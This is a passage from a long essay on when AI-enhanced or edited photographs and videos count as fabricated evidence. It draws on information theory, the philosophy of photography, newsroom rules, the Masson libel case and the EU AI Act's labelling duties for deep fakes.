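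Photographs usually do well on both scales, and Abell gives a historical explanation. A camera records the whole scene at once, while a painter adds details one at a time. Manufacturers also made cameras that mostly do the same job, perhaps because they assumed that customers wanted accurate pictures. Photography didn't have to develop this way, and its reliability may not last. A process becomes less reliable as it becomes easier to make inaccurate pictures with it.

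Abell also describes how a photograph can lose its dependence on the scene. If someone paints over it, the paint replaces what the camera recorded, and Abell no longer counts the result as purely photographic. Cropping a print, or darkening part of it in the darkroom, preserves the dependence. Abell applies the same distinction to digital editing. Software that systematically changes colours or shapes while preserving the dependence makes it easier for photographs to mislead, so it lowers the reliability of digital photography in general. Retouching pixel by pixel removes the dependence, and in Abell's view it harms only the edited picture, which is no longer a pure photograph. Viewers are still likely to mistake it for one and trust it accordingly.

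This protects photography's reputation partly by definition, and it fits AI zoom badly. The phone redraws the number plate as a normal part of taking the picture, so the over-painting happens inside the mechanism. Knowing that the picture isn't purely photographic does little to help a viewer judge how far to trust the lettering. Abell's two scales are more helpful if the viewer applies them to small lettering at that zoom setting rather than to phone photographs in general.

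### What processing cannot do

Engineers measure the link between a scene and a recording by their *mutual information*, written I(S; Y). Here S is the scene, or the part of it in question, and Y is the recording. Mutual information is the average amount by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the scene. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question between two equally likely answers. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any edit can achieve:

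I(S; f(Y)) ≤ I(S; Y)

The f stands for any procedure applied to the recording, whether a brightness slider or the largest image model. The theorem means that processing a recording cannot add information about the scene. In lecture slides for a course at Duke University, Yao Xie summarizes it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". If two scenes would have left the same recording, the software gives the same output for both or, if it uses random numbers, the same outputs with the same probabilities. Processing can also erase differences between scenes that the recording preserved.

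The recording includes everything the device captured. An enhancer that combines thirty frames of the hatchback may produce a readable license plate that no single frame shows clearly. This doesn't break the rule, because the information was spread across the frames.

The theorem applies only if the output has no further connection with the scene once the recording is fixed (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025, *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*). A model that knows this particular scene or person from elsewhere breaks the condition. Suppose the resident had filmed the same hatchback on ten earlier mornings and somebody trained the enhancer on those videos. The enhancer might then print the right plate from a smear that would fit a hundred plates. But the extra information would come from the earlier videos, which show which car usually parks in the street, not which car drove off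 that evening. A hint typed into the prompt would also add information from outside the recording.

The rule also applies to general knowledge about number plates. A model that has learned the shapes of letters and digits would have learned the same shapes whichever car was in the street. This knowledge may help interpret the smear, but anyone who knew the same facts and could measure the smear equally well would do no worse.

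### One blurred character

Suppose one character on the hatchback's plate is equally likely to be an 8 or a B, and at this distance the blur may look like an 8, look like a B, or be unclear. The enhancer never leaves a character blurred, so when the blur is unclear it prints a B, perhaps because its training data contained more Bs than 8s.

| What the blur looks like | Chance if it is an 8 | Chance if it is a B | What the enhancer prints |
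|---|---|---|---|
| An 8 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 | A sharp 8 |
| A B | 0.1 | 0.4 | A sharp B |
| Unclear | 0.5 | 0.5 | A sharp B |

Someone who studies the original blur and knows these chances can reason correctly. A blur that looks like a B is four times as probable if the character is a B than if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and a 50 per cent probability of a B rises to 80 per cent. An unclear blur has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

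Suppose this person has only the enhanced picture, which shows a sharp B. The enhancer produces a sharp B with probability 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if the character is a B, and 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 if it is an 8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a viewer who starts at even odds should be 60 per cent sure that the character is a B. A viewer who mistakes the picture for an ordinary sharp photograph, with an error rate of 1 per cent, will use a ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and become 99 per cent sure.

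Given 1,000 such plates, half with an 8 and half with a B, the enhancer would print 750 sharp Bs, and 300 of them would be wrong. In 500 of the 750 cases the blur would be unclear, so the true ratio would be 1 and the B would come from the enhancer's default. A viewer of the sharp picture can't tell those cases from the ones in which the blur did look like a B, so the enhanced pictures carry less information on average than the blurred ones, about 0.09 bits compared with 0.14.

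A more careful enhancer could print a character only when the blur looked like one and leave unclear characters alone. It would lose no information, since anyone could tell from the output which of the three blurs it started with. Yet its sharp B would have a ratio of 4, and a trusting viewer would still use 99. Someone who covers the plate with a black box for privacy destroys all its information but misleads nobody. The amount of information that survives therefore can't be the whole test for fabrication.

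The best-looking restorations can also be less accurate. Regev Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove that the smallest uncertainty a generative restoration model can achieve grows as its pictures become more realistic. Perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the problem. The average squared error of a single pixel can double in a similar way. Suppose a blurred pixel was originally either 80 or 120, with equal probability. Printing 100 is always wrong by 20, for a squared error of 400, but 100 looks like neither possibility. Picking 80 or 120 at random gives a realistic value that is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 otherwise, for an average squared error of 800.

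### What fakes do to genuine records

Viewers who can't tell edited pictures from unedited ones may also have reason to trust the unedited ones less. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis 2020) makes a similar argument about deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning that usually show people saying or doing things they never said or did. *Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. The venomous coral snake has bright bands that warn predators off, and some harmless king snakes have very similar bands. Where both live, the bands are weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

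Fallis in effect measures the information in a video by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the video is if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes make such a video more probable when the event didn't happen, so the ratio falls. How much information is lost depends on the receiver. Someone who can tell coral snakes from the king snakes that resemble them loses no information when king snakes move in.

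The same thing happens with the number plates. A viewer might see only sharp plates, nine-tenths of them from clear photographs with a 1 per cent error rate and one-tenth from the enhancer that prints a B when in doubt. If the viewer can't tell which is which, the probability of seeing a sharp B is 0.981 when the character is a B and 0.069 when it is an 8. The ratio is about 14, even for a clear photograph, which would have a ratio of 99 without the enhancer. A viewer who underestimates the enhancer's share will give its pictures too much weight, and one who overestimates it will give genuine photographs too little. Harris goes further and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge in an environment if they probably exist there, even if none actually do.

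*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) accepts that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos but argues that the loss may be negligible. It finds parallels in photography to several reasons why animal signals survive mimicry. Senders and receivers often both want accuracy, as when people post pictures of things for sale. Faking a photograph takes more resources than taking an honest one, and newsrooms punish photographers who manipulate their work. It adds that even if fakes outnumbered genuine videos, trusting videos could still be worthwhile if most fakes were funny cat clips and believing them did little harm.

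The argument that fakes are hard to make has weakened. In 2022 a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a lot of source material, whereas phone users can now change a photograph by typing a sentence. The paper acknowledges that photographs could lose their force as signals if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make. Its other replies help least when the parties to a dispute want opposite things and a mistake does serious harm. The driver of the hatchback and the owner of the car whose plate the enhancer printed have no common interest in accuracy, and believing a false plate does more harm than believing a false image of a cat.

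### When apparent weight exceeds real weight

These arguments suggest defining an edit as a fabrication when viewers will give the picture far more weight on some question than it really has. For the enhancer's sharp B, the apparent ratio is 99 and the real one is 1.5. For the empty hand behind the van, the real ratio is 1 and the apparent one might be 10 or more. The black box over the plate is not a fabrication, because it reduces both weights to nothing. Ordinary brightening usually isn't one either, since it makes the recorded shapes easier to see without adding new ones.

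On this definition, whether an edit is a fabrication depends on the question being asked. The sharp B can be a fabrication about whose car it was, but the frame can remain good evidence that a hatchback drove away. The dependence test also has this feature, which causes little trouble in practice because people normally present a picture to show something in particular.

It is harder to accept that whether a file is a fabrication also depends on the viewer. An examiner who knows the enhancer's error rates will use 1.5 and not be misled, while a juror will use 99. The same file would then be a fabrication for the juror and honest, if poor, evidence for the examiner. One could judge the file by a standard viewer, such as a reasonable member of the audience who knows only what the person presenting the picture has told them. A warning that the software may have guessed the characters would then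 count in the editor's favour, at least if it lowered the weight people gave the plate.

But suppose the public became so suspicious that nobody believed any picture. The apparent weight of every picture would fall to zero, so by this definition no edit would be a fabrication, even one that put an innocent person's face on the figure in the street. It seems better to say that the edit would still be a fabrication but would no longer fool anyone. To say that, we need to know whether the face came from the scene.

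The definition must also compare the edited picture with the original. A telephoto lens can make the hatchback look much closer to the cyclist than it was, so viewers may rely too much on even an unedited photo when judging distance. An edit that leaves that mistake unchanged hasn't fabricated anything.

No number stands out for how large the gap must be, but it seems reasonable to look at what people will do with the picture. Someone who would accuse the car's owner at 90 per cent, but not at 60, will act on the sharp B only because they misjudge its weight. The real weight may also be hard to find out. The chances in the table are invented, and to get real ones, investigators would have to run the same software on known plates filmed from a similar distance in similar light.

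### Readers who are not ideal

The data-processing inequality applies to a reader who can extract everything a recording contains, and nobody can do that with a dark, shaky video. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message can carry as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decode it, but it is useless to a human reader until somebody decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information by how much it improves the best predictions that a particular kind of reader can make. By this measure, processing can add information. This doesn't contradict the inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information more usable.

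Suppose a viewer can't tell the three blurs apart. This viewer learns nothing about the character from the original video but learns something from the enhanced one, provided they know to use a ratio of 4 for a sharp 8 and 1.5 for a sharp B. The enhancer therefore helps this viewer, even though it loses a third of the information for an ideal reader. Brightening a dark video helps in the same way if nobody could make out the figure before. The real weight stays the same or falls slightly, while the apparent weight rises from nothing towards the real weight.

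Viewers who don't know the correct ratios can do worse with the enhanced plates than without them. For a choice between two answers, Xu and colleagues in effect score a prediction by its surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the reader gave to the true answer. Lower scores are better. A viewer who ignores the enhanced plates and stays at 50 per cent scores 1 bit every time, and one who uses the correct ratios averages about 0.91. A viewer who is 99 per cent sure of every sharp character names the right one in 650 cases out of 1,000, which beats guessing, but averages about 2.3 bits because the 350 confident mistakes score so badly. Xu and colleagues' own measure never falls below zero, since it assumes that readers use the best rule available to them and can ignore the input, which people who trust a sharp picture don't think to do. A related measure for single cases can be negative,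 and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a negative value means the model would have done better without the input.

Turgeman and Tirer give the reply a firmer basis. They studied a classifier that sorts data into two classes by comparing each item with the average of the training examples in each class. They first reduced the data to fewer dimensions, keeping the whole difference between the classes and discarding much of the irrelevant variation. In their analysis, this lowered the error rate for any finite number of training examples, as long as both classes had equally many. The benefit shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows without limit, because the classifier approaches the ideal reader, for whom processing can't help. They also tested noise removal on practical image classifiers and found trends consistent with the theory.

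Enhancement can therefore help a reader with limited experience, but experiments would have to show whether it helps people recognise faces, for example. Turgeman and Tirer's classifier also had an advantage that jurors lack, because it was trained on processed examples labelled with the correct answers. Most jurors have seen thousands of sharp photographs but have probably never seen an enhanced number plate next to the real one.

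## The view that every photograph is processed and shared rules decide

Several philosophers reject an assumption behind the tests so far, which compare an edited picture with the original recording as though the recording were a plain trace of the scene. They argue that people or machines must always turn what the camera registers into something visible, and that the way this is done affects what the picture shows. If they are right, the fact that a picture was processed can't distinguish a fabrication from a record. The distinction would have to come from rules about which steps are acceptable, shared by those who make pictures and those who rely on them.

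### Why no picture comes straight from the camera

The argument began as a reply to the British philosopher Roger Scruton, who in 1981 described an "ideal" photograph. Costello (2017) explains in *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?* that, for Scruton, an ideal photograph has a purely causal relation to its subject, whereas an ideal painting depends only on what the painter intended. Looking at the photograph is therefore like looking at the scene through an empty frame. Scruton concluded that photography can't be a representational art, because such a picture can't express the photographer's thoughts. He admitted that most real photographs depart from the ideal but thought it captured what photography essentially is. In his view, a photographer who paints things in or out has become a painter.

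Dawn Wilson, who used to publish as Dawn Phillips, started the new theory of photography. In *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing*, Wilson (2022) divides the making of a photograph into stages. Light from the scene first forms an image inside the camera, and this light image keeps changing with the scene. In a blacked-out room with a pinhole facing the Eiffel Tower, the image on the far wall turns grey when clouds arrive, whereas a photo taken there on a sunny day last year still shows sunshine. Costello explains that Scruton's ideal fits the light image quite well, but the light image isn't a photograph.

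The next step is the exposure, which Wilson calls the photographic event. It leaves a register, such as tiny specks of silver in film or a tally of electrical charge in a sensor. Nobody can see the photographed scene in a register until chemicals develop the film or software converts the digital file into an image. Costello points out that different software could play the same data as sound. Wilson denies that the film or file already contains a finished but invisible picture, since some features of the final image come from the step that makes it visible.

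This gives the sceptic a strong reply to anyone who wants to see the street video as it was before processing. No such video exists, because any frame on a screen is one rendering of the register, and another program would render it differently. Masud and colleagues propose saving data from just before a phone's generative step, which would recover an earlier and perhaps much more useful rendering, but not an unprocessed video.

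Film photographers also altered their pictures. *On the Significance of Automaticity in Image-Making Practices* (Anscomb, 2019) gives examples from the medium's first decades. Around 1846, Calvert Richard Jones blotted one figure out of a group of monks on a negative. The portrait photographer Nadar reportedly employed six people to retouch negatives and three more to retouch prints. Photographers also combined several negatives in one print, sometimes because early materials couldn't capture everything in a single exposure.

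The philosopher Dominic Lopes defines a photograph as an image made by a process that includes a photographic event and further steps for producing images, and he sets almost no limits on those steps. Costello tests this definition by imagining that the painter Gerhard Richter projects a postcard of Cologne Cathedral onto a canvas, paints it in, and then drags solvent and fresh paint across it until it is nearly all grey. The canvas has a photographic event in its history, so Lopes has trouble explaining why it isn't a photograph of the cathedral.

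In her exchange with Lopes and Costello, Catharine Abell imagines a harder case, in which Richter regrets the grey canvas and repaints the cathedral from memory. The result looks like the cathedral again and carries some information from the postcard through his memory, but surely it isn't a photograph. Abell proposes that in a photograph, the steps after the exposure must be of a type that carries its information effectively (Abell and colleagues). Tracing a projected picture and matching its colours can qualify, even though it involves the painter's beliefs, but repainting from memory doesn't. A prompted AI editor falls somewhere between the two. Abell admits that it isn't clear how to set a threshold for effectiveness without being arbitrary.

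### Rules in place of a pure trace

We can ask when a photograph is a record without settling what a photograph is. According to Lopes, some practices, such as medical imaging, crime-scene photography and news reporting, exist to produce knowledge and add rules of their own. Costello says the main rule is that pictures must not encourage false beliefs about relevant facts. Retouching a wedding portrait for the couple's wall breaks no rule, but the same retouching in a crime-scene file would. On this view, a fabrication is a picture that someone presents as a record after breaking the relevant practice's rules on a point that matters.

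Such rules don't always require minimal processing. Astronomers choose filters, adjust contrast and assign colours that no eye would see. Anscomb describes a 2017 picture of the Crab Nebula, the remains of an exploded star, that combined data from five telescopes covering almost the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Astronomers disclose how they make such pictures, and the processing lets viewers see facts they couldn't see in the raw data.

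Wilson has a stricter idea of a record, based on the philosopher John Kulvicki's term "witless". A process is witless if nobody's thoughts about the content shape the result, and "witty" if someone's do. A darkroom worker who times the chemical baths exactly, without knowing or caring what is on the sheet, works witlessly. For a 2018 self-portrait, the photographer Vincent Duault painted developing fluid onto parts of the paper with a finger and left other parts blank. Wilson counts the result as a photograph in the full sense but not as a record, because a record's exposure and rendering must both be witless.

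AI causes trouble for this definition. When the phone in Masud and colleagues' example redrew an R on a licence plate as an A, no person had an opinion about the letter, so the whole process was witless. Wilson can still exclude the result, because Kulvicki also requires that a recording let people reproduce the pattern the device recorded, and an A is a different pattern from a blurred R. But tone mapping and compression also change the pattern, so someone has to decide which changes count, and Wilson leaves that to norms that people must specify and scrutinise.

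### What entitles viewers to believe a picture

A rule helps viewers only if they have reason to think that people followed it. Dan Cavedon-Taylor sets a low standard for trusting photographs. In *Photographically Based Knowledge*, he argues that photographs give knowledge much as seeing does, whereas handmade pictures give it the way another person's word does. He says people automatically accept what a photograph shows unless they have "reasons against thinking the photograph creditworthy". Anscomb (2023) adds in *#FILTERDROP* that viewers can still feel in contact with the person in a picture after learning that somebody altered it. Their feelings are therefore a poor guide to whether they should still believe what they see.

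Cavedon-Taylor's view works best when reasons to doubt photographs are rare. When ordinary phones can redraw a face, knowing that a picture came from a phone might be reason enough to doubt its fine detail, though hardly to doubt that a car drove away. Anscomb requires more than the absence of doubt, arguing that warrant should rest on how people regulated both the making of an image and its distribution.

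Two sets of pictures from the Iraq war show why distribution matters. The Abu Ghraib prisoner photographs were amateur digital snapshots, supposedly the less trustworthy kind. But testimony established who took them, when, and under what conditions, and prosecutors used them as proof. In May 2004 the *Daily Mirror* published film photographs that supposedly showed British soldiers abusing a prisoner. Experts and journalists widely dismissed them as fakes, and the editor lost his job for failing to verify them.

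Anscomb draws a checklist from cases like these. Some questions concern the image itself, such as whether the subject existed at the supposed time and whether the scene is physically possible. Others concern its context, such as whether the caption is accurate, whether other witnesses or documents support the event, and whether the picture can be traced to its source. The checklist would catch a genuine video of a collision in one town posted as a collision in another, which the dependence test missed. But it might well pass the invented hand behind the van, because the figure existed, the arm obeys the laws of physics, and the file can be traced to the resident's phone. Anscomb says that no item on the list is sufficient alone, and AI editors have become good at satisfying the questions about the image.

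In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support people's habit of believing each other, and society loses that support if this trust fails. A recording can correct a false statement, and people are less likely to make one if they know a recording might exist. If the driver of the hatchback says that the car was parked all evening, the street video can refute this. A driver who knows that half the street has cameras is also less tempted to lie.

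Rini's argument challenges the view that rules decide. If viewers are entitled to believe a recording only because they trust someone's word that nobody broke the rules, then the recording depends on testimony, and it seems strange to check testimony against it. I think this problem is real but limited.

The person who vouches for the file only has to speak about the file. A technician can confirm that the phone saved it at 8.14 p.m. and that nobody has changed it since, without any view on who hit the cyclist. The driver would also have to lie about something an independent person can check.

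### Newsrooms and contests

News organisations have the longest experience with such rules. Costello reports that in 1989, as digital editing reached professional photographers, the Associated Press (AP) adopted a policy that the content of a photograph would "never be changed or manipulated in any way". The *Los Angeles Times* fired Brian Walski in 2003 for combining two pictures, taken moments apart, of a British soldier directing civilians near Basra. Each half recorded what was in front of the camera, but the published picture showed a moment that never happened.

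The AP extended its policy to AI in August 2023, with guidance that bars staff from using generative AI to add or remove anything in photos, video or audio. World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, has more detailed guidance for its recent contests. It allows AI noise reduction and automatic adjustment of colour and contrast, within limits. It excludes generative fill and AI enlargers, on the grounds that these add information the camera didn't capture.

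A list of permitted and forbidden tools is easy to follow and fairly easy to enforce, but it only roughly reflects the real concern, which is how much detail the editing invents. Heavy use of a permitted noise remover can invent more than mild use of a forbidden enlarger. A list that covers editing software can also miss processing the phone did before it saved the file.

Rules about colour and tone are harder to apply. In 2009 the jury of Denmark's Picture of the Year contest compared photojournalist Klavs Bo Christensen's entries with their raw files and excluded him for processing the colours too heavily. As Anscomb notes, a raw file can't become a print without editing, so it never looks like the finished picture. The jury was therefore judging how far one rendering may depart from another.

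Paul Hansen's picture of a funeral procession for two children in Gaza, which won World Press Photo of the Year in 2013, caused a similar argument. The computer scientist Neal Krawetz claimed that it was a composite, but forensic experts found no evidence of significant manipulation. The ethics chair of the US National Press Photographers Association said that the public's general idea of an honest photograph is in many ways "just a convention", and that some newer techniques weren't yet part of it. It seems right that convention decides how dramatic a sky may look, but much less plausible that it decides whether the mourners were there.

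### The moon

In March 2023 a Reddit user tested the moon pictures taken by a Samsung phone. They shrank a photograph of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until the detail was gone, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the screen from across a dark room. The phone produced a moon with craters that the screen hadn't shown. Samsung replied that the camera recognises the moon and uses a learned model to enhance the detail, and that users can switch the feature off. In January 2024 Patrick Chomet, a Samsung executive, told the website TechRadar that there is no such thing as a real picture, since AI already helps with things like focus and zoom.

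The moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so the added craters are probably in the right places. That may be enough for a souvenir. But the phone would have added them whether or not they were visible that night, so the photo could easily mislead someone who wanted to know whether a thin cloud was covering part of the moon.

Chomet's remark sounds like the new theory, but the new theorists don't draw that conclusion. In an earlier paper, Wilson accepts that some photographs show particular features because the scene had them, and says philosophers are right to agree on this. She objects to the idea that every photograph is a record, but her objection allows that some are.

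The fact that all pictures are processed doesn't imply that no picture is more real than another. All accountants round their figures, but an invented invoice is still fraud. A phone's estimate of a car's colour depends on the car, but when a tool removes a surgical mask from a photo and draws a mouth in its place, that mouth doesn't depend on the person's real one.

However, the same operation, such as calculating a colour from neighbouring pixels, can be harmless for a car door but decisive for a distant traffic light. The light may cover only a pixel or two, and whether it looks red or green can then depend on values that the software estimated from pixels the lamp barely reached. The new theory helps here because it discourages people from assuming that standard processing is safe for every question.

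### Whether a rule can make an invented detail evidence

If a newspaper let its staff use AI to complete any hidden hand, told its readers so, and always followed the rule, nobody would be cheating. A picture in which AI had drawn a hidden hand as empty would meet the newspaper's standards, but it would not be evidence of what the hand held.

In Abell and colleagues, Abell disagrees with Lopes about what the rules do. She thinks that how well a process carries information doesn't depend on the rules that govern it. Rules matter because they affect which processes people use and help viewers recognise the effective ones. A community could therefore be wrong about its own rules and trust a process that carries information poorly.

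A shared rule can give an added feature a meaning, but the feature is evidence only if the rule ties it to a measurement. Astronomers' colours are arbitrary, but they meet this condition. If the rule is to show X-rays in blue, viewers can see from the blue where the telescope detected X-rays, although nothing in the sky looked blue. The rule "draw the likeliest hand" ties the hand only to the model's training data, so the drawn hand carries no information from a measurement of the real one.

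Enforcing rules against invention, for example by firing people like Walski, can still make pictures by photographers who never altered anything better evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a camera with a clear view of a hand shows it correctly 99 times in 100, and that an AI tool filling in a hidden hand draws an empty one 90 times in 100, whatever the hand held. If the tool supplied the hand in a fifth of the pictures that reach an editor, and the editor can't tell which, a picture is about 5 times as likely to show an empty hand if the hand was empty as if it held a bottle. If a well-enforced ban cuts the tool's share to one picture in a hundred, the ratio rises to about 52.

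Kim Schreier argues in Debates in Aesthetics (2024) that readers trust news photographs because they know roughly how newspapers work and expect editors to refuse pictures from photographers who aren't sincere and competent. Schreier adds that phone algorithms now edit a picture the moment somebody takes it.

The resident who filmed the street has no editor and has signed no code of conduct. The phone's maker chose the processing largely to please customers and may change it with the next software update. A great deal of evidence now comes from people in the resident's position, and the rules of photojournalism don't apply to them. A shared rule for their recordings would have to come from someone with authority over phone makers, or over the people who publish and rely on the pictures.

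## The view that only a change of meaning counts: transparency law

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose software generates or alters pictures, video or sound must mark the results so that other software can recognise them. Lawmakers didn't want a mark on every photo that a phone has tidied up, so they exempted minor edits. Whether an edit counts as minor depends largely on whether it changes what the content means. Applying this test to evidence gives another definition of fabrication: an edited recording presented as a record is a fabrication if the edit has changed, on a point that matters, what a reasonable viewer would understand it to show.

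This definition has an obvious appeal. Brightening the street video may change every pixel but not the meaning, whereas redrawing one character of the number plate can send the police to a different car. The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so nobody has to decide which tools count as generative. It also covers an edit that the dependence test allows. If somebody crops the cyclist out of the frame, everything still visible depends on the scene as it did before, but viewers now see only a hatchback driving down a street.

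### Words inside quotation marks

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a test of this kind to quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives after lecturing on his theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and quoted him at length in a magazine article and then a book. Masson sued for libel over six passages. None of them matched the tapes word for word, though the two sides disagreed about whether some interviews had not been taped.

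As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm had knowingly or recklessly published something false. The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it makes a "material change" to the meaning. It rejected a stricter rule under which any deliberate change to the words inside quotation marks, beyond correcting the grammar, would count. The Court reasoned that people ramble, speech has no punctuation, and reporters have to edit it to make it intelligible, so nobody can expect complete accuracy.

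The Court then compared the passages with the tapes. Malcolm had quoted Masson as saying he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape he had said that he "just liked it" and had talked about returning to his family's roots. The Court thought this difference immaterial, but it held that a jury could find a material change in the other five passages. In one of them, Masson says he doesn't know why he added a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis to his lecture, but on tape he says he added it because he really believed it. About another passage, Masson complained only that Malcolm had left out a crucial part, which is comparable to cropping an image.

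A lower court had used a looser test, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court agreed that writers need this freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words. But readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is passing on what the speaker said, not interpreting it.

This distinction applies well to the number plate. When an upscaler turns an ambiguous smear into a crisp 8, the 8 may be a rational interpretation, but the image presents it as something the camera recorded, just as quotation marks present words as something a speaker said. An examiner who writes that the character is probably an 8 makes the same guess but openly presents it as an interpretation.

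*Masson* is a weaker guide in other respects. The Court was deciding when a misquotation can be libel, so it cared about changes of meaning that could damage a reputation. Even then, a change of meaning wasn't enough for Masson to win. According to Middle Tennessee State University's online article *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two later trials found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not reckless. The judges also had tapes, so they could compare most of the quotations with what Masson had said, whereas nobody has a recording of the arm behind the van.

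### The marking duty and its exceptions

Article 50 of the AI Act contains two duties that affect edited recordings. *Providers*, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, must make sure the systems' output carries a machine-readable mark that people have a way to detect. *Deployers*, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must tell audiences when an image, video or sound recording is a deep fake.

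Providers' duty to mark content does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", where it does not "substantially alter" the input "or the semantics thereof", or where a law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. *Substantial alteration* is the legal idea of a change large enough to alter what content conveys, and "semantics" refers explicitly to meaning. The Act's similar phrase "substantial modification" refers to changes made to an AI system after its release, such as a change in its intended purpose, not to changes to a photograph.

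The exception mentions the input data as well as its meaning. When a prompted editor regenerates a whole frame to make it brighter, nearly every number in the file changes, but the meaning may not change at all. Read literally, the Act might require a mark for that edit. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, addressed such questions in guidelines published on 20 July 2026 as the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably rely on them heavily.

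The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, without "generating new content". It considers an alteration substantial if a system has significantly manipulated the data or their meaning. It wants this judged case by case, based on the format, the type of content, the style, and changes that affect meaning, style or intent. Including style makes the test broader than the one in *Masson*. If a tool can make both minor and substantial edits, only the substantial ones need a mark.

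The Commission also gives examples, and these changed a good deal within ten weeks. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* for consultation on 8 May 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2026), that draft treated object removal, face alteration and the colouring of black-and-white images as substantive changes.

| Edit | May 2026 draft | July 2026 guidelines |
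|---|---|---|
| Reducing noise | Minor | Minor if the meaning and substance stay the same |
| Sharpening | Minor if limited | Minor if done for clarity |
| Colouring a black-and-white picture | Needs a mark | Minor |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Needs a mark | Minor |
| Blurring a face | Needs a mark | Minor |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new frame shape | Not listed | Minor |
| Removing or adding an object | Needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes the meaning and substance |
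| Replacing a face | Not listed | Needs a mark |
| Combining pictures | Needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes how people, objects, events or facts appear |

In May, the Commission mostly asked whether an edit added or removed information. By July, it was asking whether the addition or removal changed the meaning. The July test works better for blurred faces, because viewers can see the blur and won't draw a false conclusion from it, but it works worse for colouring. If a model colours a black-and-white security video and gives somebody a red coat, nothing in the picture shows that the model added the red, and a witness may later remember a red coat.

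Several of the minor edits also add new content, which the Commission says standard editing never does. Colouring and pixel filling presumably qualify under the other exception because they add content without substantially altering the input. Whether they are exempt would then depend mostly on what counts as "substantially".

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to go back and label content generated before August. Companies that breach the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

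The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 and judged it adequate. The code gives companies a recognised way to comply. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, it asks providers for several layers of marking and deployers for labels on deep fakes. The newsletter article AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* reports that the first draft had separate categories for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, with different disclosure requirements, and that the second draft, in March 2026, dropped them. AI Central suspects that the Commission couldn't find a workable definition. To illustrate the difficulty, it compares a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who uses the same kind of tool to invent a picture of a politician.

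### What makes a deep fake

The deep fake rule uses a different test. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered, that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented pedestrian on an ordinary street counts but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.

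The Commission explains that authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or the way it was made, and that truthfulness concerns whether its facts are right. The definition joins the two with "or", so a picture can apparently be a deep fake even if it is accurate. Suppose the figure's hidden hand really was empty, and the invented arm is correct. The edited video would be truthful about the hand, but it would still falsely appear to be a recording of it. On this point the deep fake definition is closer to the dependence test than to *Masson*.

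The Commission treats the false appearance as an objective matter that does not depend on the deployer's intent. This suits AI editing, because an investigator may honestly believe that the enhancer has revealed the plate. In *Masson*, by contrast, the main issue was what Malcolm knew or recklessly ignored, because the Court was deciding when a person can be liable for a falsehood.

The Commission also says deployers must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children, older people and others who may be easier to fool, rather than an average viewer. Content may count as a deep fake even if it would mislead only part of this audience. But it may not count if viewers don't expect it to be authentic, as with special effects in a film. This is sensible for films, but fewer things would count as deep fakes if audiences stopped expecting authenticity in other settings too.

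Small changes to existing content might not make it a deep fake. The Commission's examples include lighting adjustments, noise removal and edits to background details, such as removing a passer-by. The Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial AI editing of the background "beyond standard technical, editorial practices" may damage people's perception of the image as authentic and truthful. The May draft described such damage as likely and made no allowance for editorial practice, so the final version leaves more to newsrooms' own rules.

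The resident who filmed the street probably has no duty to label anything. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, somebody who makes a deep fake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media is not a deployer. The May draft had treated a person who posts a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy as a deployer. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. The company behind the editing software must still mark the file, but viewers won't see that mark unless they check for it.

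### California and India

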